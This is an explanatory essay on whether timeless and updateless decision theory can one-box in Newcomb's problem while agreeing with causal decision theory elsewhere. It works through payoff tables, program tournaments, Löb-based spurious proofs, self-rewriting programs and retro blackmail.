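# Can timeless and updateless decision theory solve Newcomb-like problems without special rules and still agree with causal decision theory elsewhere?

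## The claim and the theories it compares

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. A decision theory is a rule for making such choices. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued mostly over two of these rules. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had done them. The two agree about most ordinary choices but disagree in thought experiments where the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, often a prediction or the behaviour of a copy of the agent.

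By 2012 several writers, many of them on the internet forum LessWrong, had proposed further rules for these cases. A compact statement of what the new rules should achieve comes from orthonormal (2012), in *Decision Theories*, an introductory post of 13 March that year. The byline carries only that username; common attribution gives it to the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire. A better decision theory, he wrote, should meet five conditions:

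1. It should be at least as formalizable as CDT.
2. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's. In games with one player it should always be right. In zero-sum games with two players it should reach a Nash equilibrium or do better, so long as the other player is willing and able to do the same.
3. It should beat CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some agents who end up in mutual defection with a CDT player should end up in mutual cooperation with a player who follows the new theory. That player should not cooperate with a partner who defects, and "arguably" should defect against a partner who would cooperate regardless.
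4. It should take one box in Newcomb's problem.
5. It should be reasonably simple and do without a pile of ad-hoc rules, since the aim is to handle the prediction of actions in general.

He added that three candidates "seem to meet these criteria". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the first, timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that output has effects. Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent picks the policy (a complete map from possible observations to acts) that is best by the probabilities it held before observing anything. In ambient decision theory, a close relative of UDT, the agent counts only the consequences it can prove follow from a choice.

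The word "seem" is an important qualification, but orthonormal dropped it in the comments under the post and described the three as the theories that pass the conditions. Vladimir Nesov, listed in the post as one of their developers, complained in the comments that the field was far too immature to be called "advanced decision theory".

The simplicity condition raises the question of whether the mathematics of self-reference counts as simple. According to orthonormal, formalizing any of the three tends to draw heavily on this mathematics, including Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Without such tools, two agents that simulate each other would never finish. His post does not say that this mathematics counts as simple. The stipulation appears explicitly in LessWrong discussion outside the post, but only in a parenthesis and without an argument.

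### Utility, dominance and equilibrium

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that compares acts by expected utility is indifferent between a certain utility of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10.

The Prisoner's Dilemma supplies an example for most of the other terms. Two players, X and Y, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Decision Theories*, X's listed first, the game looks like this:

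| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| X defects | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part II*, orthonormal explains that any game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

One act dominates another if it turns out better whatever the rest of the world is like. Here defecting dominates cooperating, because X gains 20 by defecting in either column. Dominance reasoning is sound only if the columns of the table do not depend on the row the agent picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a lazy student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying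 changes how likely he is to pass. Nearly all of the disagreement between CDT and its rivals is about what kind of dependence counts.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table above. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 30 to 10. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but it is not an equilibrium.

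In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock, Paper, Scissors is the usual example, and a table of the row player's winnings is enough, since the column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No pair of fixed throws is an equilibrium, since at least one player could always do better by switching. The equilibrium is for each player to throw at random, choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each. That strategy averages 0 against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it, but it also gains nothing from an opponent who plays badly. Against someone who always throws Rock, an example orthonormal uses in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, Paper earns 1 every round. His condition on zero-sum games therefore allows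 a theory either to find the equilibrium or to do better than it.

### The two formulas

Suppose that exactly one of the states S₁, S₂, and so on obtains, and that each combination of an act A with a state has a utility U(A & Sᵢ). Both theories multiply utilities by probabilities and add up. They differ over which probability to use. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act:

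V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ), where P(Sᵢ | A) = P(Sᵢ & A) / P(A).

CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ), where A > Sᵢ means "if A were done, Sᵢ would obtain".

Robert Stalnaker suggested using P(A > Sᵢ), the probability that state Sᵢ would hold if the agent did A, in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a 1978 publication. If the act has no causal influence on the state, P(A > Sᵢ) equals P(Sᵢ), so the probability doesn't depend on the act. Other versions include Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, including in Newcomb's problem.

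A coin of unknown bias shows the difference. Heads on the second toss is more likely given heads on the first, according to the conditional probabilities EDT uses, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Gibbard and Harper therefore described the quantity EDT calculates as a measure of news value, and kept the word "utility" for the causal quantity.

### Three test problems

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

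| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the box is full, so CDT uses the same p for both options. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

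For EDT the choice is evidence about the prediction. If Omega is right 90% of the time, one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two boxes are worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05%. That accuracy must hold separately for people who take one box and people who take two. A commenter on *Decision Theories* observed that an Omega who predicts two boxes for everybody is right 90% of the time in a population where a tenth of the people take one box, and that it makes sense to take both boxes against that Omega.

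The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy uses the payoffs already given, but Y now runs the same decision procedure as X, and X knows this. The players cannot communicate. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, then under CDT cooperation is worth 10 + 40p and defection is worth 30 + 40p, so X defects. The copy defects too, and each gets 30. Orthonormal stresses that a CDT agent defects even when it could prove that the two decisions will be identical. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 50 because the copy will also cooperate, and defection is worth 30 because the copy will also defect, so X cooperates. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in 1979, pointed out that each player faces a Newcomb problem in which the other player's move takes the place of the prediction.

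In the smoking lesion, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Should someone who would enjoy smoking abstain? *Decision Theories* mentions the problem by name only and supplies no payoffs. For illustration, let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1,000, let cancer cost 1,000,000, and let everyone with the lesion, and nobody else, get cancer:

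| | No lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Smoke | 1,000 | −999,000 |

CDT assigns the lesion the same probability whether or not the agent smokes, so it values smoking 1,000 higher than abstaining. Now suppose that 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of abstainers do. EDT then values smoking at −799,000 and abstaining at −200,000, so a simple EDT agent gives up the pleasure of smoking even though smoking would do it no harm.

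The numbers in this table are Newcomb's with 1,000,000 subtracted from every entry. Subtracting a constant changes no ranking, so the two problems have, in effect, the same payoffs. In both, the act is correlated with a state it does not cause. Neither formula takes account of any further difference between the problems. A CDT agent takes both boxes and smokes. An EDT agent, if the correlations are strong enough, takes one box and abstains. orthonormal made much the same point when a reader pressed him on the example. He said that the explanations of why EDT one-boxes and why it abstains look isomorphic, so a basic implementation has to get one of the two wrong. He requires a theory that takes one box and smokes. Such a theory has to use some information that the two formulas leave out, presumably about how the correlation arises, since Omega responds to the agent's way of deciding and the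 lesion does not.

### Where CDT and EDT fall short

CDT does well on formalization and simplicity. It fails the condition on Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent gets $1,000, and the condition on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent never achieves mutual cooperation, even with its own copy.

CDT can succeed in both one-player and zero-sum games, but its formula alone does not guarantee success in zero-sum games. A CDT agent may treat its opponent as an uncertain part of the environment. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, such an agent will play Paper every time if it thinks Rock is slightly more likely than the other throws, and an opponent who predicts this will play Scissors. For this reason, orthonormal conceded in the comments that CDT is a class of theories. Some treat other players as part of the environment, others look for an equilibrium, and they can give different answers. The CDT program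 he wrote in *Part II* exploits an opponent whose move it can deduce and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. This stronger version of CDT is the benchmark that TDT and UDT have to match.

A second correction from the comments concerns the assumption that makes CDT fail, which is that simultaneous decisions are independent. The post had tied this assumption to the ordinary idea that causes come before effects. A reader objected that identical twins decide alike without backward causation, because their decisions share a past cause. orthonormal agreed and revised the post to say that independence is itself the main assumption and does not follow from causes coming before effects.

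EDT takes one box and cooperates with its copy. According to *Decision Theories*, it falls short on the smoking lesion, which is a one-player problem, and on formalization. Several readers disputed the first charge. Suppose the lesion works by making people want to smoke. An agent who already knows how much it wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from its own decision, so P(lesion | smoke) equals P(lesion | abstain), and EDT recommends smoking. This is a good reply, but it depends on the lesion working through something the agent can observe in itself, and it leaves EDT without a general account of which probabilities the agent should use. On this last point, orthonormal answered that EDT's recommendation depends on the reference class in which the agent places itself, and that nobody knew how to formalize that choice. A more basic problem is that the formula divides by P(A),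 so the value of an act is undefined when the agent is certain it will not do it.

One of the five conditions is itself contentious. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich are among the philosophers who defend one-boxing, but many others think that taking both boxes is rational and that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. *Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft for a LessWrong FAQ, says that CDT's supporters may be the majority of decision theorists. These supporters accept that CDT agents end up poorer in this case, but they still think a theory that recommends one-boxing is mistaken, however elegant its reasoning.

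The LessWrong theories are meant to give a combination of answers that neither older rule gives. Yudkowsky claims that TDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, achieves mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and agrees with CDT in Solomon's Problem, a close relative of the smoking lesion.

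## How a program can reason about its own choice

The formulas for CDT and EDT don't specify how an agent arrives at its probabilities, and human agents raise side issues, such as whether their memories are accurate. In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, orthonormal sets these issues aside by imagining a tournament among computer programs. Each decision theory is written as a program, so anyone can check what it does in a given game.

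### The tournament

A programmer submits a program, X. In each round, X plays a game, G, with another program, Y. X outputs one of x₁, x₂, …, and Y outputs one of y₁, y₂, …. X's programmer then receives U(xᵢ, yⱼ) and Y's programmer receives V(xᵢ, yⱼ), so the payoffs depend only on the two outputs. Both programs can read the code of X, Y and G. A program can obtain its own code by quining, a standard trick for writing a program that reproduces its own text. Each program has its own source of randomness, so it can mix its outputs as a player of Rock, Paper, Scissors does. No program retains information from earlier rounds or rewrites itself.

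Many of the opponents come from other programmers who also want prizes. The organisers add some test cases, such as a program that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Newcomb's predictor, and perhaps exact copies of X. A copy's winnings do not go to X's programmer, and X cannot tell whether it is the original. There are plenty of prizes, so the programmer has no reason to harm opponents and only wants the highest average payoff per round.

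The predictor fits this format if G rewards it for matching X's choice. One-player games also fit, because Y can be a program whose output does not depend on X's code, such as an opponent that always throws Rock.

One reader objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing a different game from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. orthonormal agreed, but thought that some real situations are closer to the open-code version, such as a cold war in which each side has spies in the other's government. I think the objection limits what the tournament can establish about people, who mostly can't read each other this well, but it doesn't affect the comparison between programs.

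### What a program can deduce

X could always play its part in a Nash equilibrium, but then it would win nothing extra from the opponent that always throws Rock. To do better, X has to work out what Y will do, so orthonormal gives every program an inference module. The module takes a statement about the code and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". An automated theorem prover that gives up after a fixed time would be enough. He assumes throughout that the module is valid, meaning it never returns a wrong answer.

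No valid module can settle every question, as both Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem (the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop) imply. Suppose Y runs X's module on the question "Will Y cooperate?" and then does the opposite of its answer. Either definite answer would be wrong, so a valid module has to return "unknown". Such questions can arise even when Y isn't designed to contradict the module, because X may be trying to deduce Y's output while Y is trying to deduce X's.

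### The naive rule

The most obvious way to use the module is a rule that orthonormal calls naive decision theory:

1. For each possible output xᵢ, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, the payoff is uᵢ".
2. If this works for every output, choose the one with the largest uᵢ.
3. If it fails for any output, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Suppose X follows this rule and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, with the payoffs given earlier. The two programs have the same code, so the module can prove that their outputs are equal. X therefore gets 50 if it cooperates and 30 if it defects. It cooperates, which CDT never does, and it does so without a special clause about copies. The worst case also looks harmless, since a program that can't find its proofs falls back on an equilibrium.

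The trouble is that the proofs are about X itself. Consider a game with no opponent, in which X gets $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b. The programmer hopes that X will prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is 1", then prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is 10", and then output b. But the following run is just as consistent:

1. X proves "X outputs a".
2. X proves "if X outputs a, the payoff is 1".
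3. X proves "if X outputs b, the payoff is 0".
4. X compares 1 with 0 and outputs a.

The third line is true, although it looks like a mistake. In the logic that theorem provers use, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. X does not output b, so every statement that begins "if X outputs b" is true, including one that puts the payoff at minus a million. The third line is therefore a spurious conditional. The first line is also true because X outputs a, which it does because of the third line. X loses $9 even though the module has proved only true statements.

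A calculator can show the same circularity. If the question is "What is 2 + 3?", the only correct output is 5, but if the question is "What will this calculator return for 2 + 3?", it can return 42 and be correct, because 42 is then what it returns.

A valid module can produce spurious conditionals only about outputs that X does not choose. For the output X does choose, the "if" part of the conditional is true, so the stated payoff must be the one X receives.

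The order in which X looks for proofs determines which of the two runs takes place. One commenter concluded from this that the naive rule is underspecified rather than faulty. That seems right as a description of the rule, but a programmer still needs some assurance that the program will take the $10.

### Why the quick repairs fail

Forbidding X to prove any statement of the form "X outputs xᵢ" would block the first line of the bad run but wouldn't solve the problem, because a statement can be about X without looking like it. Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so a claim about whole numbers can also be a claim about what some program will do. There are infinitely many such codings, and orthonormal points out that X provably cannot recognise all the ones that describe its own inference module. X could therefore prove a harmless-looking arithmetic statement that implies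 what X will output, and the spurious conditionals would follow.

One hope is that the genuine conditionals are simpler, so a sensible search will reach them first. Vladimir Nesov argued for this in the comments, saying he could not see how an opponent might make the search find a spurious proof before the natural one. Orthonormal admitted that his own worry was speculative. cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev, another developer of these theories) gave the answer in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

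His agent, A, gets 5 for outputting 1 and 10 for outputting anything else. A checks a proof supplied by a separate program, Q, rather than searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some output is best, A chooses that output. Otherwise, A uses its own method to decide. An output a is best if, for some payoff u, this statement holds: if A outputs a, the payoff is u, and if A does not output a, the payoff is at most u.

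Q is the malicious part. Let S be the statement "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 5, and if A does not output 1, the payoff is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs, ignores everything that is not a proof of S, and returns a proof of S if it finds one. The argument that A falls for it has four steps:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then Q eventually finds a proof of S and gives it to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid, and outputs 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because A does output 1. So S is true.
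3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. So S really is provable, Q finds the proof, and A outputs 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

The proof also shows that the ban on self-prediction would achieve little, because the claim that A outputs 1 needs to appear only under the supposition that S is provable.

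Nesov explained the result by noting that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it rejects natural proofs. If the agent acts on any valid proof it receives, this difference is enough to make the preferred conclusion true. Validity is therefore too weak a requirement for an inference module, since a module can return only valid proofs and still lead the agent to a bad choice.

Q is plainly rigged, but cousin_it thought that somebody might build a module with the same flaw by mistake. Suppose the game runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. Any natural proof that the output that earns the 10 is better has to follow that calculation to its end, so the proof becomes long. The spurious proof doesn't need to follow that branch of the game, so it stays about as short as before. A module innocently designed to start with the options likely to have short proofs could then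 reach the spurious proof first. He did not prove that this happens for a particular module.

In some games the genuine conditional has no proof. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game in which output 2 pays 5. Output 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) is consistent, and 0 otherwise. The agent outputs 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs 1, the payoff is 10", and otherwise outputs 2. Almost no mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so output 1 should be worth 10.

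Suppose the agent outputs 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs 1, the payoff is 10". It also proves that the agent outputs 1, because the proof the agent found can be checked within Peano arithmetic. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and with it that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, and in that case the payoff is 0. This whole argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs 1, the payoff is 0". The agent outputs 2 and gets 5, whatever order it searches in.

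orthonormal cites a second construction, by the LessWrong user gRR, in which the inference module is honest and the game is malicious. Here A goes through proofs in Peano arithmetic from the shortest upwards and acts on the first that shows some output to be best. The game does some proving of its own. It adds to Peano arithmetic the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and searches up to some very large length for a proof that A outputs 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for output 1 and 0 for anything else. If it doesn't, it pays 10 for output 2 and 0 for anything else. gRR argued, again by way of Löb's theorem, that the game finds its proof and A ends up with 5.

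*Part I* treats this as proved, but the eleven-step proof that gRR posted under cousin_it's example has a gap. Its second step assumes that if output 1 is best in the sense of the conditionals, no other output can be. cousin_it replied with a case in which two outputs are best. Suppose A outputs 2 and the payoff is 0. Then "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 1, and otherwise it is less than 1" is true, and so is "if A outputs 2, the payoff is 0, and otherwise it is at most 0". This counterexample is correct, and gRR did not answer it in that thread. The proof may be fixable, but until someone fixes it, the result about the malicious game is a plausible conjecture, and the case against the naive rule should rest on the malicious module.

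As a last repair, X could instead try to prove statements of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then Y outputs yⱼ" and look up the payoff afterwards. orthonormal could not find a way to exploit this version in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone must give X a trustworthy payoff table, since X can't safely work one out from the game's code. The new conditionals can also be spurious, in which case X might take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against its own copy.

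The problem persisted after the tournament. Benson-Tilsen (2014) formally analyzes agents that search for proofs of such conditionals in a known, deterministic world, and what happens when they know too much about themselves. Designers of proof-searching versions of UDT add a rule to exclude the bad proofs.

### Substitution

orthonormal's next post takes a different approach, which is to have X rely only on statements whose truth does not depend on what X will output. The tool for this is substitution. Wherever the code of G refers to "the output of X", put in a particular value xᵢ. Wherever it refers to "the output of Y", put in yⱼ. Then run or analyse what is left.

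In the example with $1 and $10, the code of the game amounts to "if the output of X is a, pay 1; otherwise pay 10". Substituting a gives "if a is a, pay 1; otherwise pay 10", which comes to 1. Substituting b gives "if b is a, pay 1; otherwise pay 10", which comes to 10. Neither calculation mentions X, so neither depends on what X later does or on an assumption about X that could turn out false. With the correct payoffs, X chooses b and gets $10.

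Doing this for every pair of outputs gives X the complete payoff table, U(xᵢ, yⱼ) and V(xᵢ, yⱼ). The naive program also needed such a table to compute a Nash equilibrium, and *Part I* simply assumed that X had it.

### The CDT program

With a reliable table, X can run a version of causal decision theory:

1. Use substitution to work out the payoff table from the code of G.
2. Try to deduce the output of Y.
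3. If this succeeds, choose the output that pays X most against it.
4. If it fails, play a Nash equilibrium strategy chosen in advance.

Some circularity remains, because Y may read X's code and base its output on it, but this is harmless here. If a valid module deduces that Y outputs yⱼ, then Y does output yⱼ, and the payoffs U(xᵢ, yⱼ) that X compares in step 3 come from the table and do not depend on which option X ends up choosing. X can take account of Y's reasoning about X when it deduces Y's output. But it treats that reasoning as if it concerned an unrelated program and holds Y's output fixed when comparing its own options, which is why the program counts as causal decision theory.

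orthonormal makes three claims for it. In one-player games it acts optimally, provided that the module can deduce Y's output. This is clearly right, since step 3 picks the best reply to what Y actually does. The program also acts optimally in zero-sum games, which holds up in the sense his conditions require: a best reply to a known strategy pays at least as much as the equilibrium does, and the fallback is the equilibrium itself.

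His third claim is that nobody can exploit the program. He means that either X receives at least its payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, or Y receives no more than its own payoff in that equilibrium. If this held, an opponent who cares only about its own payoff would gain nothing by pushing X's payoff below that level.

As a claim about all games, this is too strong. Here is a counterexample, with X's payoffs first:

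| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| x₂ | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |

Whatever X does, Y gets 1 more from y₁ than from y₂. X's best reply to y₁ is x₁, so the only Nash equilibrium is x₁ with y₁, which gives X 3 and Y 2. But Y's programmer can exploit X by submitting a program that always outputs y₂. X deduces this and chooses x₂, which gives it 1 instead of 0. X therefore gets 1 rather than its equilibrium payoff of 3, while Y gets 3 rather than 2.

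No program can meet both standards in this game. Against an opponent that always outputs y₂, X is in a one-player game where the optimal choice is x₂, and any program that makes this choice breaks the guarantee against exploitation. orthonormal noticed a tension of this kind himself. He mentions a variant that plays the best reply only if it gives X more than the default equilibrium does, and otherwise sticks to that equilibrium. In the game above, the variant would choose x₁, which satisfies the guarantee by holding Y down to 1, but X gets 0 when it could have had 1.

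The conflict cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because Y can gain only what X loses and X's best reply never leaves X worse off than the equilibrium would. The five conditions require agreement with CDT only in one-player and zero-sum games, so the program remains a fair benchmark for the newer theories.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

For Newcomb's problem, let Y be a predictor, P, that reads X's code and earns its own payoff by predicting X's choice correctly. Substitution gives X the usual four amounts. X then tries to deduce P's prediction. If it succeeds, it takes both boxes, because they pay $1,000 more than the opaque box alone whichever prediction P made. If it deduces neither prediction, it plays the only equilibrium, in which X takes both boxes and P predicts that. A predictor able to follow this reasoning leaves the opaque box empty, and X gets $1,000.

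X's programmer would have done better to write a program that takes one box and makes this easy to deduce from its code. The CDT program has no step that could take this fact into account.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Defecting gives X a higher payoff whichever move it deduces for its copy, and the equilibrium it falls back on is mutual defection. The copy runs the same steps, so both defect. In general, whenever one output is better for X against everything Y might do, the program will choose it.

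The naive rule would have cooperated here, as long as it found the genuine conditionals, because it relied on the fact that X and its copy must produce the same output. The CDT program's module can prove that fact just as easily, but the program never uses it. The program substitutes a hypothetical value for X's output only in the code of the game. It makes no substitution in Y's code, which also refers to X, so its prediction of Y is the same whichever option it is considering.

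## What makes a repair to causal decision theory ad hoc

The quickest way to make the CDT program cooperate with its copy is to add a rule for that case. In orthonormal's version, X first checks whether the payoff table is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's code equals its own. If both are true, X cooperates. Otherwise it runs the CDT program as before. He calls such a program a CliqueBot, because it cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everyone else. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article from an online encyclopedia, credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the same check for identical programs.

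The CliqueBot is as formalizable as CDT, since it can tell from the payoff table whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and can easily compare its own code with its opponent's. The new rule never applies in a zero-sum game, because both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It never applies in a one-player game either, because there is no opponent's code to compare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two CliqueBots get 50 each, while two CDT programs get 30 each. A CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, and it gets 70 against a program that always cooperates.

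A single extra comment in Y's code would break the match, so orthonormal extends the rule to programs that are written differently but are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. It is tempting to shorten this check and have X cooperate whenever it can prove that its output in this game equals Y's. He warns that such a program can end up cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates. The proof uses Löb's theorem:

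1. Let S be the statement "X's output equals Y's output". Y always cooperates, so S amounts to "X cooperates".
2. If S is provable, X finds the proof (assuming that it searches long enough) and cooperates, which makes S true.
3. The formal system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem it proves S.

X therefore cooperates and gets 50 when it could have gotten 70. An opponent that always cooperates makes this a one-player game, so the shortcut violates the second condition in *Decision Theories*.

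The longer check avoids this, and adding a clause that makes X take one box in Newcomb's problem would satisfy the fourth condition, leaving only the fifth unmet. orthonormal considers the clause about copies well justified but still ad hoc, and he objects that patches give no guidance on more complicated problems. They also miss chances to cooperate. If one programmer adds the Newcomb clause and another does not, their programs behave differently in Newcomb's problem and so are not equivalent. They therefore defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each would cooperate with its own copy.

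### Binding oneself in advance

An agent can also keep CDT's formula and prepare before Omega arrives. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions that take effect automatically, with no chance to reconsider. If a CDT agent makes such a resolution to take one box before Omega examines the agent, the resolution causes Omega to fill that box. Under CDT, the resolution is therefore worth $1,000,000 and doing nothing is worth $1,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for the ability to make it. In Arbital's version, the agent hires an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot if the agent also takes the transparent box.

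The ability to bind itself also leads a CDT agent to treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently, though their payoffs are in effect the same. An agent that expects to face the smoking decision has no reason to bind itself to abstain, because resolving to abstain would not remove the lesion. Yudkowsky makes this point with a gene that leads people to chew gum, and takes it as evidence that the two problems differ in structure. A CDT agent that can bind itself therefore takes one box and smokes. These are the answers orthonormal wants, and the agent reaches them without a special rule for either problem.

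A problem arises after Omega has either filled the box or left it empty. If the agent then unexpectedly gets a chance to dismiss the assistant for $100, it will pay, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the box empty. If the box is empty, the agent ends up with $800, having paid $100 to hire the assistant and $100 to dismiss him.

A defender of CDT can reply that this is not inconsistent, because the agent's preferences never change. It always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want something different later, but the CDT agent binds itself to influence Omega. Only an early decision can do that, so it is reasonable to value early and late decisions differently. Yudkowsky answers that people who decide early to take one box receive the same money as people who decide on the spot, and that the purpose of a decision is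 its outcome. He admits that this argument barely disguises the original disagreement, since a causal theorist will say that only those who decided early caused the money to be there.

Both sides can accept that binding has practical limits. It may help only if the other party knows about it. Yudkowsky discusses a game from Edward McClennen in which a player gets 2 without binding itself, 3 if it binds itself and the opponent knows, and 1 if it binds itself in secret. The agent must also learn of the problem early enough to bind itself. If it first hears of Newcomb's problem after Omega has filled the boxes, CDT gives it no reason to do so, while an agent that takes one box without any preparation still gets the million.

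### A program that rewrites itself

A program that can change its own code can commit itself to a choice without an assistant threatening it with a gun. It could add an exception for Newcomb's problem, but it does not have to know in advance which problems it will face. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out that CDT instead recommends a successor that always does whatever would have been best, judged by the causal effects of the rewrite.

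Suppose the program rewrites itself at 7am and will later meet two Omegas, each with its own pair of boxes. One scanned the program at 6am and the other scans it at 8am. Both fill their boxes at 9am and both predict correctly, since the early Omega can work out from the 6am code what the program will write at 7am. Let p be the program's probability that the early Omega will fill its opaque box. At 7am the program calculates:

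| | Omega scanned at 6am | Omega scans at 8am |
|---|---|---|
| Successor takes one box | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000 |
| Successor takes both boxes | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000 |

The rewriting can affect what the later Omega finds, so the program writes a successor that takes one box from that Omega. The early Omega has already finished its scan, so p is the same in both rows, and the successor takes both boxes from that Omega. The early Omega foresaw this and left its box empty. The successor gets $1,000,000 from the later Omega and $1,000 from the early one, although both knew equally well what it would do.

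Arbital's *Son of CDT*, named after the usual term for this successor, adds that later programs keep the same cutoff. If the successor rewrites itself again at noon, the new program still uses the 7am cutoff.

The result assumes that the program can specify its successor's behaviour case by case. If it could choose only between CDT and always taking one box, it would expect switching to gain $999,000 from each late Omega and lose $1,000 to each early one. It would switch unless it expected to meet more than 999 early Omegas for every late one.

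Copies raise the same issue. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If a CDT program can rewrite itself before it is copied, it becomes a cooperator, since its copy will then cooperate too. If the copying comes first, each program treats the other as independent, expects no gain from becoming a cooperator, and defects. The program's preferences are the same at both times, but CDT treats more of the world as fixed after the copying. A CliqueBot would have cooperated in either case.

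### Retro blackmail

Humans may have little reason to worry about the early Omega, because hardly anyone could predict a person in such detail from a record of how they used to think. A computer program is more likely to face such a predictor, since anyone who has kept its original code can make these predictions.

Soares and Fallenstein first describe an ordinary case of blackmail. A program has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its code has built a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. A program that would refuse never receives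 the demand. A program that follows CDT can therefore avoid the blackmail by rewriting itself to refuse, if it does so before the researcher obtains its code.

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code. The program then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher uses the original code to predict whether it will. Let q be the program's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The program expects to lose $150 million × q if it rewrites itself to refuse payment, and $100 million × q if it doesn't. Rewriting has no causal effect on the original code, so q is the same either way and refusal looks worse. The program leaves itself unchanged, the researcher foresees this, and the program loses $100 million. A program that expected the researcher's simulation to reach the same decision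 it did would have rewritten itself and lost nothing.

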